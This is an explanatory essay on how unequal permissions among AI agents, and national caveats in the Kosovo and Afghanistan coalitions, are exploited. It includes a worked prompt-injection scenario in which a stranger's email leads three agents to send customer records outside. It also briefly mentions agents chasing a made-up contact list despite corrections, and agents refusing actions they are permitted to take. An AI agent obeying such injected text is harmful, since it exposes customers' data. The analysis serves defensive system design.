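# Unequal permissions among agents in multi-agent AI systems, and how the differences are exploited

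## How agents in one system come to have different permissions

A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI agents that work in a shared environment and can affect what the others do or know. An agent is a program built on an AI model, now usually a large language model, that chooses actions and carries them out with tools. It might search a database, edit a file, run code or send an email. The agents seldom all have the same permissions. One may read a company's customer records while another may read only its public website, or one may pay an invoice while another may only draft the payment. Engineers mostly introduce these differences on purpose, as a protection, but someone can exploit them wherever agents with different permissions or rules interact. Computer security experts knew of such weaknesses long before there were AI agents. Military coalitions face a similar problem, because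 governments often send troops to a joint operation under different orders about the use of force.

### Orchestrators, subagents and tools

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a program that repeatedly plans a step towards its goal, takes an action and observes the outcome. The language model does the planning, but it only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Permissions can therefore be set outside the model, in the harness or in the service behind a tool, where clever wording cannot change them, though it can still change how the model uses the permissions it has.

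A common design puts one agent, called an orchestrator, in charge of the others. In the AI company Anthropic's Research system, for example, a lead agent coordinates the work and delegates parts of it to specialised subagents, which run in parallel. A subagent is any agent that another agent starts or calls to do part of its task. Delegation means handing over the task together with some of the rights needed to do it. Some systems also create subagents while they run, without a person starting each one.

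Agents can influence one another through channels that nobody planned. Reid and colleagues count a shared file system as a link between agents, just like a direct message, and they describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, while looking for the list, created an empty file with a fitting name. Agents that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for four days, although people kept telling them that there was no list. Nobody was attacking the system, and a chart of which agents may message each other would not have shown that they could also influence each other through files.

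Reid and colleagues found that companies in mid-2026 had many agents but rarely built systems in which the agents coordinate by design. Coding tools were the main exception. In customer service, for example, a router often passes a query to one specialist agent, and only one agent is active at a time. This picture is rough because they talked to a selection of firms and did not survey the market.

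### Why designers make permissions unequal

Agents in one system have different permissions mainly because of a rule called least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the rights its job needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the rule its classic form. Limiting rights reduces the damage that an accident or error can do. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves investigators fewer programs to check after a misuse.

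Their example of unequal rights is an airline. A reservation clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might keep the list from the reservation clerk for a good reason: if the police ask for it, the airline wants a manager at the right level to review the request. The inequality makes sure that a certain decision reaches a certain person. (It also creates a seam, since a reservation clerk can always ask a friend at the gate.)

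Most software runs with more permissions than it needs. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a score. On the common operating systems of the time, it ran with all of the player's rights and could have searched the player's email for something to sell. An AI agent with a broad set of credentials is in a similar position, and text written by a stranger may also influence what it does.

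The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies the rule to AI agents. It recommends separate agents for separate functions, with strict boundaries at the handoffs, and suggests roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and an "Actuator" that takes actions in the outside world. The agent that reads untrusted material can then be separate from the agent that can do harm. Equal permissions would be worse because every agent would need all the rights that any of them needs, so an attacker would have to deceive only one agent to gain the use of them all.

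Some differences in permissions are not carefully designed. The same guidance describes a procurement agent that gets broad access to finance, email and contracts at the start for convenience, and nobody reviews that access again. Other agents come to rely on its output. The guidance also mentions a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Such differences provide no protection, and they leave a few agents with broad permissions that an attacker would want to use.

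### Permission and authority

An agent's permissions are the actions it may take directly. Its authority is everything it can bring about, including through other agents that act on its requests. Miller and Shapiro adapted this distinction from earlier work on how rights spread in computer systems. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has the authority to read the file without having permission.

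In ordinary English, "permission" and "authority" are close to synonyms, and "authority" suggests an official mandate, which is the wrong idea here. In *Permity*, Nicol (2026) proposed new words for both on a specialist mailing list, and Alan Karp replied with the example of a web server. Only the administrator and the server program have permission to read the file that contains a home page, but anyone who requests the page sees its contents, because the server reads the file and shows it to them. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the file could hold secrets. Karp added that a caller's authority changes when the service changes its behaviour, even if the caller's permission stays the same.

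This is why a list of permissions does not reveal authority. One also has to know who can send requests to whom, and what each recipient does with a request. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways of putting a limit on the answer. An analyst can look only at the arrangement of permissions, follow every permitted path and ask whether an effect could travel along it. That yields a dependable "no" or a "maybe", because it assumes the worst about every program on the way. An analyst who also knows how some of the programs behave can turn some of the maybes into noes. (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions of both terms and of these limits.)

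The second method is often practical for a conventional program, since someone can read the code. It is much harder for an agent built on a language model. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known weaknesses of such models, so an agent that refused a request in testing may accept a rephrased one later. A cautious analyst therefore remains unsure about many of the agent's possible actions.

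The principle of least privilege is also ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro ask whether it means least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. A system can keep permissions to a minimum and still grant far more authority than necessary.

### Three agents and one email

Suppose a company handles its customer mail with three agents.

| Agent | Permission | Passes requests to |
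|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Read mail from outside | Records agent |
| Records agent | Read customer records | Mailing agent |
| Mailing agent | Send mail outside | No other agent |

This is a good design on the first reading of least privilege. The intake agent, which deals with strangers, cannot open any records. The records agent has no contact with the outside, and the mailing agent cannot look anything up. Normally, when a customer asks for a copy of her last invoice, the intake agent passes the request on, the records agent finds the invoice, and the mailing agent sends it.

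Then a stranger sends a complaint. Halfway through it, the stranger writes that the company's auditors need the names and balances of all customers in one region, and gives an address.

The stranger is attempting prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. It can work because the model receives the email's text together with its owner's instructions and has to tell the two apart by reading them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that one cannot recognise an attack from its words alone. A line such as "delete this file" may be a legitimate clean-up request from the user or sabotage from a stranger. They therefore define indirect prompt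 injection, the kind the stranger is attempting, as an agent following instructions from an unauthorised source and taking an action that does not serve the user's task. In direct prompt injection, an authorised user enters a prompt that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as those of the company that runs the agent.

If the injection works, the intake agent treats the paragraph about the auditors as part of the job. It asks the records agent for the list and includes the address. The records agent receives a request from another agent in the same company, and perhaps nothing in it shows that a stranger chose the words. It reads the records and passes the list and the address to the mailing agent, which sends the email. Each agent has stayed within its permissions. The stranger was permitted only to write to a public address, but had the authority to obtain the records through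 the agents.

Every fix has a drawback. Cutting one of the links would stop the leak, but it would also stop the invoices. The company could let the mailing agent write only to addresses already on file, which would stop this stranger but not an attacker who is also a customer. It could instruct the records agent never to release data in bulk, but it would again depend on the model to follow the instruction. Reid and colleagues cite a test by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models that summarised meetings for several parties leaked private information in roughly 40 percent of cases, despite explicit privacy instructions. That was a different task, so the figure does not apply to the mail example, but the result is a reason not to rely on an instruction alone.

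A more direct remedy would track each request's provenance, or where it came from. The records agent, or a check placed in front of it, could then see that the request began in a stranger's email. Siu and colleagues include this tracking among the requirements of their framework, but they present it as an ideal and do not claim that it can be built perfectly. Ordinary logs may not help much. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, the malicious actions appear under a trusted agent's name, and the audit trail looks legitimate.

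### Soldiers under unequal rules

Troops in the same military coalition can have different permissions. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and how a military may use force. A national caveat is a further restriction that a government puts on the troops it lends to a coalition, beyond the coalition's common rules. One government might forbid its soldiers to leave a certain district, while another might forbid its soldiers to take part in riot control. Caveats like these affected operations in Kosovo in 2004 and during the campaign in Afghanistan.

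A military coalition resembles a multi-agent system in that its members work on a common task under unequal limits. A coalition commander, like an orchestrator, has to give each job to a unit that is allowed to do it. A list of caveats, like a list of permissions, does not show what the whole force can do at a given place and time, because that depends on which units are there and whether others can reach them soon enough.

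The comparison with military coalitions is weaker in other respects. Least privilege is an engineering choice by someone who can see the whole system, whereas each government writes its caveats for its own reasons. A national contingent answers to its government and can ask it for an exception. Its officers can also question an order that seems odd. Language models do this poorly. According to Reid and colleagues, their training generally does not teach them to doubt the authority of whoever prompts them, and agents tend to assume that a request from another agent has been approved. A soldier can break a caveat and answer for it afterwards, while a program that lacks a permission normally gets an error. I expect coalitions to be more useful for understanding tasks that fall between the rules than for understanding deceived agents.

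### Four forms of exploitation

A confused deputy is a program or agent that is led to use its rights for a party that lacks them. The standard example is a compiler that Norm Hardy described in the 1980s. In the discussion that Nicol started, Mark Miller calls the problem one of many kinds of excess authority.

Agents pool permissions when two or more of them combine their rights to do what none could do alone. This can happen without deception, because individually harmless actions can add up to a result that the rules should have prevented.

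A coverage gap is a situation that needs action but in which no agent present is permitted to act. The damage comes from inaction, and an opponent who knows the agents' limits can choose a time and place where none of them may respond.

Someone can also take a request from agent to agent until one accepts it. The outcome then depends on the most lenient agent they can reach, so a refusal by the strictest agent offers little protection.

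## Kosovo, March 2004: troops who were not allowed to act

On 17 and 18 March 2004, crowds of ethnic Albanians attacked Serbs, Roma and other minorities across Kosovo, which the United Nations had administered since the war of 1999. The NATO-led Kosovo Force (KFOR) was responsible for keeping the province safe. In several towns and villages, its soldiers stayed in their bases or withdrew while rioters burned houses. A German commander later said that his troops had followed their regulations exactly. The riots show what a coverage gap can look like, although restrictions on the troops explain only part of what went wrong.

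### The riots and the force that met them

Three Albanian boys drowned in the river Ibar on 16 March. Television stations reported that Serbs had chased them into the water, but UN investigators could not confirm this. By the next afternoon, people were rioting all over Kosovo. Human Rights Watch's *Failure to Protect*, published that July, gives the authorities' count of 33 major riots with about 51,000 participants. Nineteen people died, eight Serbs and eleven Albanians. Rioters burned at least 550 homes and 27 Orthodox churches and monasteries, and about 4,100 people lost their homes or fled. International Crisis Group's *Collapse in Kosovo* (2004), written within weeks of the riots, gives the same death toll but counts over 700 homes, including damaged ones.

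According to Human Rights Watch's *Background*, a chapter of the same report, KFOR had shrunk from 50,000 troops in 1999 to 18,500, and only about a third of these, roughly 6,000, had duties directly related to combat. The rest did support work. Even if all 6,000 had reached a riot, each would have faced eight or nine rioters. There were also about 3,200 UN police and a new local force, the Kosovo Police Service, with some 5,700 officers and almost no riot equipment.

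Four multinational brigades divided the province among them, with France leading in the north, the United States in the east, Sweden in the centre and Italy in the southwest.

### What the caveats restricted

Almost every country with troops in KFOR had put caveats on their use. Human Rights Watch lists limits on using deadly force and on leaving a particular sector, and a duty to ask the national authorities before certain activities. Experts at a U.S. Institute of Peace meeting three weeks after the riots added that some caveats prohibited crowd control altogether.

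Rules that would each do little harm alone can together exclude every unit within reach, because a unit barred by any one of them cannot help in a riot.

Asking a government for permission also takes time. Daltveit (2007), in *The March 2004 Riots in Kosovo*, a thesis by a Norwegian major at a US Army college, describes a case from 2001 in which caveats made it hard for KFOR's commander to send troops to the Macedonian border. He solved the problem by negotiating with the governments concerned, which Daltveit takes as proof that good leadership can make up for weak command arrangements. But the border operation lasted months, leaving time to negotiate, while in March 2004 a village could burn down in an afternoon and a night.

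The weapons that troops were allowed to use also differed by country. In IWPR's *Kosovo Peacekeepers Try to Rebuild Reputation* (September 2004), a Swedish captain said his troops could use tear gas but not rubber bullets, while another officer said the Czechs had passed laws allowing their soldiers to use rubber bullets. Many soldiers had neither. In Djakovica, thirty to forty Italian soldiers defended a church and five elderly Serb women against several thousand people. Human Rights Watch's chapter *The Violence* cites two of the women as saying that the soldiers had orders not to use their guns on the crowd and had no tear gas or rubber bullets. The soldiers got the women out but lost the church. Troops can't use a weapon against a crowd if they are banned from using it or don't have it, so it is hard to tell afterwards how much a caveat mattered.

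### Prizren

Prizren was in the Italian-led sector. Daltveit puts the number of German troops there at about 3,600. Only 36 Serbs still lived in the town centre.

A crowd gathered on the afternoon of 17 March. At first it seemed unsure what to attack. It stoned the UN building and burned some vehicles, then crossed the river to the Serb quarter and the Orthodox seminary. None of the Serbs whom Human Rights Watch interviewed saw a German soldier in the area during the attack. One man escaped his burning house by breaking through the kitchen wall. Another, aged 61, died in the seminary. The crowd faced about 350 local police and several dozen UN police without tear gas, rubber bullets or water cannon. An Argentine riot police unit normally based in Prizren had gone to help elsewhere.

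UN police commanders repeatedly asked for German troops. An anonymous UN official told Human Rights Watch that some 400 German soldiers had prepared to leave their base but never received the order. He believed that a single tank early on would have sent the crowd home. The International Crisis Group reports that crowds and deliberate traffic jams stopped reinforcements from reaching soldiers who were already under pressure, which partly excuses the Germans. Both accounts may be true, but of different units or different hours of the night.

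A few kilometres outside the town, fifteen German soldiers guarded the fourteenth-century Monastery of the Holy Archangels. The only road to it was a narrow one through a gorge. About 200 people arrived at around 8:45 p.m. According to the monks, the soldiers stood on the bridge while the crowd waded through the river around them. In a version Daltveit quotes, the crowd first sent a delegation with a white flag, which promised that nobody would be harmed and said the crowd only wanted to burn down the monastery. The soldiers evacuated six monks and two visitors, and the crowd burned the monastery. Germany's deputy defence minister later commended the sergeant in charge for preventing bloodshed.

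In an interview that April, the German commander in Prizren, Colonel Dieter Hintelmann, defended his troops by saying that protecting buildings was not their task and that they could fire only in self-defence. If he described the rules correctly, they left a coverage gap. Soldiers could rescue the people inside a church or house, but had no duty to defend the building once it was empty. The delegation at the monastery offered the soldiers almost exactly that bargain, in which they would take the people out and leave the building undefended.

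His defence is weaker for the seminary, because people were inside while it burned and nothing he said would have forbidden soldiers to drive there and bring them out. It also doesn't explain the next day, when rioters turned on the UN mission and the German garrison again sent no reinforcements, although almost all of its troops were in the camp.

The many soldiers near Prizren did not come, and probably no one else could have arrived in time. KFOR's only reserve, a Norwegian battalion, was on its way to a battle at the Serb village of Caglavica, south of the capital Pristina. Italian troops in the same sector faced riots in Djakovica and near Pec.

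### Svinjare

The village of Svinjare, in the French-led sector, was about 500 metres from a large French logistics base. Several hundred Albanians set out for it on the afternoon of 18 March and walked past the base. UN police had reportedly warned KFOR two hours earlier that a crowd was gathering.

About fifteen Moroccan soldiers were in the village with two vehicles. They had orders to stop the crowd and moved to the edge of the village, where several UN police cars joined them. The crowd left the road, ran around them and set fire to the first houses. Then a Polish riot unit of the UN police arrived, dispersed the crowd for a while and put out the fires in six or seven houses. Fairly modest force had worked, but the Polish commander told the villagers that he could stay for only half an hour, because there was trouble everywhere, and that they had to leave.

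The village leaders went to the base to ask for protection. One of them told Human Rights Watch that a Belgian colonel offered fifty soldiers, but only if they stayed together at the school and in the centre and did not spread out to guard the houses. When the leaders got back, the women and children had already left. The Moroccans took the men to the base as darkness fell, when most of the houses were still intact. During the night and the next day, looters burned all 137 Serb homes, and troops from the base did not intervene.

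The permissions of the soldiers in the base are less clear than those of the soldiers in Prizren. A French spokesman told the International Crisis Group that there had been too few soldiers in the base, which leaves open whether rules also restricted them. One Greek company there had already shipped its weapons home. The colonel's condition may have come from a Belgian caveat, but it may equally have been caution, since fifty soldiers spread over a village would have been easy to overrun.

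KFOR headquarters had also passed on false intelligence that many thousands of armed Albanians were marching on the nearby town of Mitrovica, so the French brigade concentrated most of its forces there, north of the river. Headquarters had told the French general that it had no troops to send him. The unit that was willing and equipped to defend Svinjare had to leave for other emergencies, and the soldiers who remained nearby did not take over.

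### How much the caveats explain

Human Rights Watch wrote that caveats "severely hampered" KFOR, but did not give them a separate heading in its six conclusions about why protection had failed. Those conclusions cover surprise, too few troops, poor riot training and equipment, weak coordination, attacks on the international organisations themselves, and the needs of the local police. Human Rights Watch also admitted that it lacked the access to commanders and internal documents needed for a proper explanation.

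KFOR certainly planned poorly, in ways that had nothing to do with caveats. The bridge in Mitrovica was the best-known flashpoint in Kosovo, yet no soldier stood on it when the first crowd crossed on the morning of 17 March. An officer who had arrived at headquarters the day before told Daltveit that the plans were outdated and the staff untrained for a crisis. After KFOR's commander sent his reserve to Caglavica, he did not try to form a new one.

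Missing equipment is also a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. Human Rights Watch points to a British battalion with riot experience, whose commander was convinced that his men could have controlled the crowds. But the battalion arrived on the evening of 18 March, when the rioting was already dying down, so his belief was never tested.

The brigade commanders' autonomy may have mattered more than any single caveat. A KFOR spokesman told Human Rights Watch that the overall commander could not give brigade commanders orders, only "guidance". If that is accurate, the overall commander could not have ordered a company from one sector to another even if every caveat had been lifted. An orchestrator in an AI system would have the same problem if it could only suggest tasks to its subagents, whatever their permissions.

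Caglavica is the best comparison for testing whether the rules made inaction unavoidable. Swedish troops there, later reinforced by Norwegians and others, held off thousands of people for two days, at times under gunfire. An officer told Daltveit that two of his colleagues shot the driver of a truck that was about to plough into their line. Soldiers who stand between a crowd and a village can end up defending the village by defending themselves, which never happens if they remain in camp. This suggests that even a narrow rule on shooting left commanders more choice than Hintelmann allowed, though the Swedish rules may have differed from the German ones in ways that nobody has published. The stand also tied up more than three quarters of the brigade's combat power, and in nearby Kosovo Polje no KFOR troops came to help while rioters burned at least a hundred homes.

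Reluctance to act is the hardest cause to separate from the caveats. The unnamed UN official in Prizren blamed commanders who feared for their careers, and a commander with that fear has a strong reason to read a restriction as strictly as he can. On the available evidence, the caveats probably explain much of what the soldiers did at the monastery, where the German government praised their conduct. They explain less at the seminary, and it is unclear whether they explain anything at Svinjare.

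NATO and Germany each reviewed what their troops had done, but the documents that could settle the question were not made public. Amnesty International's *Kosovo/Kosova (Serbia and Montenegro)* (2005) shows that a year later the organisation was still asking KFOR and several NATO governments to publish their findings.

### Whether the rioters knew the limits

A German officer in Prizren told a newspaper quoted by the International Crisis Group that the crowds "knew exactly how far they could go" without provoking the soldiers into shooting. The white flag at the monastery fits his account. At Svinjare, many arsonists felt safe enough to write their names and home villages on the houses they had gutted.

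These accounts contain no evidence that anyone knew the caveats of particular countries or chose targets because of them. The crowds went where Serbs lived. The heaviest attacks were on Caglavica, where the soldiers fought back, and a crowd returned there on the second day. In Prizren the crowd began by wandering about. More likely, people discovered the limits by testing them or remembered earlier incidents. In November 2003, for example, a crowd had stoned a convoy of returning Serbs, and the Austrian escort had fired into the air and turned back. An attacker can exploit such limits without knowing the soldiers' orders, for instance after seeing that they do not react to the first burning house.

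### What changed afterwards

By September 2004, NATO countries had eliminated half of the caveats, according to a press report summarised by the news site OODA Loop. Troops could move more freely across the province and take part in crowd control. The summary wrongly describes all nineteen dead as Serbs, so its other details deserve some caution. The World Socialist Web Site (2004), a partisan outlet, named Germany, Italy and Belgium among the countries that had lifted restrictions on direct policing. It also reported that people blamed the old rules for leaving two thirds of the troops unable to respond effectively. Human Rights Watch gives the same share for troops in support roles, so someone may have confused the two.

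KFOR worked on the other causes at the same time. Its units began to practise riot control in larger formations, with battalions from different countries training with each other and with the UN police. Some differences remained, and the Swedes were still not allowed to use rubber bullets.

There was little chance to see whether this helped. IWPR describes only minor unrest in the following months. On 30 August, UN police arrested 31 Albanians who were blocking roads in Pristina. Many people criticised the arrests, and a UN spokesman suggested that the police might enforce the law less vigorously in future because of public feeling. No KFOR caveat was involved, so the episode is not direct evidence of whether the remedy worked, though it does show that a force with full permission to act may still decide not to.

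Daltveit, writing three years later, wanted to eliminate national caveats but did not expect any government to give up all control of its soldiers. He proposed that a commander be free to use every unit anywhere in the mission area, under shared rules of engagement. He considered this most urgent when a force is shrinking, because fewer troops have to cover the same ground and each restriction leaves a larger gap in coverage.

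## Afghanistan, 2003 to 2014: one coalition under many rules

NATO took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan in August 2003. At first ISAF had to secure only Kabul and its surroundings, but by the end of 2006 it was responsible for the whole country. It then had 32,000 troops in 37 national contingents, according to a news report excerpted by OODA Loop (2006), and its commanders complained that caveats were holding back the fight against the Taliban. Afghanistan offers better evidence than Kosovo on how caveats work, because researchers could compare many contingents over several years.

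Each contingent answered to two chains of command. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes how ISAF headquarters directed operations through five regional commands, while each government kept disciplinary and administrative control of its own soldiers. In the north, one German general belonged to both chains because he led both the regional command and the whole German contingent. The United States led a separate counterterrorism mission in Afghanistan, Operation Enduring Freedom, and the German parliament largely kept German troops out of it.

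### What the caveats covered

The most important caveats restricted where troops could go. Fighting was heaviest in the south and east, but many contingents in the quieter north and west could not be sent to those regions. German troops generally had to stay in the north. Their defence minister could let them leave temporarily if ISAF's success required it, and in 2009 some German electronic warfare specialists worked at the large base in Kandahar. German officials told the political scientists Saideman and Auerswald that NATO commanders had never asked for German troops to help an ally, but officials from allied countries disagreed (*Comparing Caveats*, 2012).

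Other caveats limited what troops could do once they were in the right place. When NATO changed ISAF's rules of engagement to allow more offensive operations, Germany let the change pass but added a remark exempting its own soldiers. German soldiers could use lethal force only against an attack that was under way or about to begin, so they could not fire on fighters who were retreating or moving to a new position.

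*NATO at War* (2009), an earlier conference paper by Auerswald and Saideman, gives some stranger examples. One country's soldiers could not join missions alongside those of a historical rival. One ally apparently refused to carry Afghans, even injured ones, in its helicopters. Caveats could also restrict information. Because of the ban on taking part in Operation Enduring Freedom, Germany could not pass on pictures from its reconnaissance planes if someone might use them for counterterrorism. The United States and Britain belonged to both ISAF and Enduring Freedom, so the pictures might reach only part of ISAF or nobody.

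Some caveats also affected Afghan troops. ISAF placed mentoring teams of 30 to 40 soldiers with Afghan army battalions to help them plan and to arrange artillery and air support. If a battalion with German mentors went to fight outside the north, the mentors stayed behind. French mentors could travel with their battalion only after a phone call to Paris.

### What the commander knew

Governments normally declared their official caveats to NATO and the other contingents. Saideman and Auerswald put the number of known restrictions at between 50 and 80, using figures from two senior NATO generals. Nobody knew how many unofficial caveats existed, and more than one senior officer called them "insidious". A commander might discover one only when a contingent declined a task.

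Some units feared a political backlash at home and imposed restrictions on themselves that their governments had not ordered. Officers called these "soft caveats". An AI agent can cause a similar problem if its training leads it to refuse an action it has permission to take. An orchestrator that plans from the agent's permissions alone would not account for the refusal.

Outsiders found it hard to find out even what the simple rules were. Several officers told Auerswald and Saideman that one country's troops could not operate at night. A Canadian member of parliament who had stayed at a German base identified the country as Germany, but German politicians and officers denied it. German officers also denied having any caveats, although they acknowledged several restrictions.

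The rules could also change without much notice. In April 2009, the German defence minister lifted some limits on offensive operations and heavy weapons. Members of the parliament's defence committee were surprised to learn of this in July. Saideman and Auerswald think German troops probably returned to the stricter practice after an air strike near Kunduz that September. Unless the German government told NATO more than it told its own parliament, a commander's list of German restrictions could have gone out of date twice within six months.

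### Why the caveats differed

Saideman and Auerswald wanted to know why some governments restricted their troops so much more than others. They interviewed about 85 senior officials and officers, compared Canada, France and Germany in detail for 2003 to 2009, and rated the 16 contingents that had at least 500 troops in December 2009. They based the ratings mainly on geographic restrictions and limits on offensive operations.

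They expected coalition governments to impose more caveats. Parties in a coalition have to agree before troops can go abroad, and the least enthusiastic party can demand conditions in return for its consent. Those conditions are hard to remove because several parties would have to agree again. A president or a prime minister with a single-party majority needs to bargain less, so the caveats depend more on that person's views.

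| Type of government, as they grouped it | Tight caveats | Medium caveats | Loose caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition during at least part of the mission | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Denmark |
| Other | Romania, Spain | Australia; Canada and France at first | Poland, United Kingdom, United States; Canada and France later |

Seven of the eight countries in the coalition group had significant caveats, which fits the theory. Oddly, the group includes Turkey, whose last coalition government ended in 2002, before NATO took over ISAF, and leaves out Australia, which had a coalition until 2007. If the two were swapped, seven of the eight coalition countries would still have significant caveats, but three of the other eight would have tight ones. The pattern survives, but it rests on 16 countries and fairly rough ratings.

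For the second group, Saideman and Auerswald looked at the experiences of the people in charge. In Canada, the government left most decisions about caveats to the head of the armed forces. General Ray Henault, who held the post until 2005, remembered Somalia, where Canadian soldiers had beaten a prisoner to death and caused a national scandal, and he kept tight control. His successor, Rick Hillier, had served in the Balkans and found the restrictions there very frustrating. Under Hillier, officers in Afghanistan quickly gained much more freedom. French caveats loosened after Nicolas Sarkozy replaced Jacques Chirac as president in 2007, because Sarkozy wanted more influence in NATO and believed he had to commit more to Afghanistan to get it.

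This part of the explanation is less well tested, because the two researchers got the idea that past experience mattered from their interviews. The Canadian case therefore illustrates the idea more than it confirms it. The researchers also spoke to over 30 Canadians but only 15 Germans and 10 French people.

Their case against the rival explanations is fairly strong. Public support for the mission averaged 21 percent in Poland and 38 percent in Germany, yet Polish troops had loose caveats and German troops had tight ones. Spain kept tight caveats even though terrorists linked to al-Qaeda had killed 191 people there in 2004. National culture may explain part of Germany's caution, but it changes too slowly to explain what happened in Canada within a year or so.

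### Working around the rules

Since at least the mission in Bosnia, NATO officers had entered each contingent's declared restrictions, or caveats, in a spreadsheet and planned operations around them. Doing this in advance saves time in a crisis, but it works only for restrictions that are declared and precise. At a summit in Riga in November 2006, governments agreed that commanders could use even restricted troops anywhere in Afghanistan "in extremis". Nobody was sure what counted as an emergency of this kind, so commanders still could not include those troops in their plans.

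Each contingent also had an officer who held its "red card" and could tell ISAF that the contingent would not take part in an operation. Some of these officers could decide for themselves, but others often had to call home, and the delay could hurt operations. In 2004, officials in Canada sometimes took 24 hours or more to answer. Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, a Canadian who led the NATO effort in Kabul, occasionally had to look for troops from another country while officials in Ottawa deliberated. According to several Canadian officers, French mentors and their Afghan battalion arrived about a day late after a large prison break in 2008 because they needed permission from Paris.

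Governments may have approved most requests. Andrew Leslie, who commanded the Canadian contingent in 2003, found that Ottawa almost always approved his, often immediately. But a commander can still lose an opportunity while waiting for approval, or give the task to someone else because he doesn't know when the answer will come.

In 2004 Hillier commanded all of ISAF, but a Canadian colonel controlled the Canadian troops and often refused to let him use them. To override the colonel, Hillier would have had to call Ottawa. He called the troops "CAN'T BATs", a pun on CANBAT, NATO's abbreviation for a Canadian battalion, and frequently used more flexible contingents instead.

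The quickest solution is to give each task to a contingent that is allowed to carry it out, since nobody has to wait for permission. NATO wrote its plan for Afghanistan broadly enough for governments to opt out of particular missions. But the least restricted contingents then get most of the dangerous work and have fewer reserves. Hillier thought a heavily restricted contingent would have no effect in the south and might meet with disaster. Other officers thought it could at least help guard bases. Moving one contingent could also free another. When France sent a battalion to Kapisa, a dangerous area near Kabul, some American units could move south, where ISAF needed them most.

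As in Kosovo, the restrictions were harder to work around in combination. In the Associated Press' *In war-by-coalition, allies can be `first enemy'* (2009), NATO commander John Craddock said that individual caveats seemed reasonable at first but built on each other until they began to "sink the ship".

Canada eventually removed most of the delay by letting its officers act without waiting for approval from home. By 2006, they could conduct operations as they saw fit, within general limits, but had to inform their headquarters in advance whenever possible. David Fraser, who led the Canadian troops during their heaviest fighting since the Korean War, said that he never reached the limits of his orders. However, Ottawa gave up much of its chance to stop a bad operation before it began. Designers of AI agents face a similar choice when they decide whether a person must approve an action or only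 see a record of it.

### What the caveats cost

*Fighting Against Allies* (Kingsley, 2014), a doctoral thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, is the most extensive study of the effects. Governments keep most caveats secret, so Kingsley drew partly on diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 and 2011. She also interviewed and corresponded with officers, most of them from New Zealand.

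Kingsley judged the effect of caveats by "unity of effort", the military principle that forces from different countries should work together towards a common aim. She asked whether ISAF's security forces could still share the same tasks under the caveats, and how far they planned and carried out operations together.

Kingsley counted more than 200 caveats between 2002 and 2012. This may be consistent with the figure of 50 to 80, because she covered a whole decade and had access to leaked documents. She also found that caveats constrained about a quarter of ISAF's troops throughout the period, however large the force was. In November 2006, that would have been about 8,000 soldiers. Commanders could still use some of them, since a soldier who may not leave the north can still patrol there. But she found that limits on combat stopped large contingents in the north and west from doing everything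 necessary to protect Afghans from insurgents.

She concludes that caveats delayed ISAF's progress and seriously damaged its effectiveness. The delays in Kabul and the missing mentors make some damage very plausible, but its extent is harder to judge because ISAF also had too few troops for its task. We also can't simply compare ISAF with the same force without caveats, because, as Saideman and Auerswald point out, a divided government might send no troops at all if its reluctant members could not set conditions. Unity of effort is a useful measure of how well the contingents worked together, but it doesn't account for soldiers who were sent only because their governments could attach caveats.

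### Did insurgents exploit the caveats?

Kingsley also concluded that combat caveats "enabled" the insurgents. Saideman and Auerswald wrote that caveats and low troop numbers together gave the insurgents "breathing room". Both claims could be true even if the insurgents didn't know about the caveats. A stronger claim is that the Taliban deliberately operated where ISAF's troops were most restricted, and the German-led north is the obvious place to test it.

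The north was fairly calm until 2008. Then attacks and roadside bombs increased, and by 2009 insurgents were mounting ambushes with dozens of fighters. According to *The Insurgents of the Afghan North* (2011), a report by Giustozzi and Reuter for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation, ISAF's contingents had tried to avoid fighting, escalation and casualties while the Taliban were building up their strength. When the situation got worse, the contingents had no effective response, mainly because politicians in Western Europe would not support a more aggressive approach. By early 2010, the Taliban controlled or influenced several districts of Kunduz province and the northern half of neighbouring Baghlan, and had pursued retreating German troops.

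Like the crowds in Kosovo, the Taliban could have learned some of the limits from experience. Fighters who noticed that German soldiers stopped shooting at attackers who withdrew could attack, leave and return later.

Giustozzi and Reuter explain the Taliban's growth differently. From 2005 the Taliban sent political agents to the north to recruit sympathetic mullahs and appeal to discontented Pashtuns, the ethnic group of most Taliban members. They put their own clerics into mosques and religious schools. NATO and the Afghan government thought these efforts had failed because they did not lead to attacks at first. Later the Taliban also recruited Uzbeks, Turkmens and some Tajiks. Their mobile courts, usually a mullah and two assistants on motorcycles, decided cases quickly and without bribes, and even people from neighbouring areas used them.

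The Taliban also had a reason unrelated to Germany to expand into the north, because a presence there supported their claim to be the government of the whole country and not only a movement of southern Pashtuns. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, summarised by the Afghanistan Analysts Network (2010), describes a "grand design" with encouragement and incentives from the Taliban leadership in Quetta, Pakistan. According to a report by Wörmer for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, German decision-makers chose Kunduz in 2003 without understanding the old factional conflicts there, which were only dormant.

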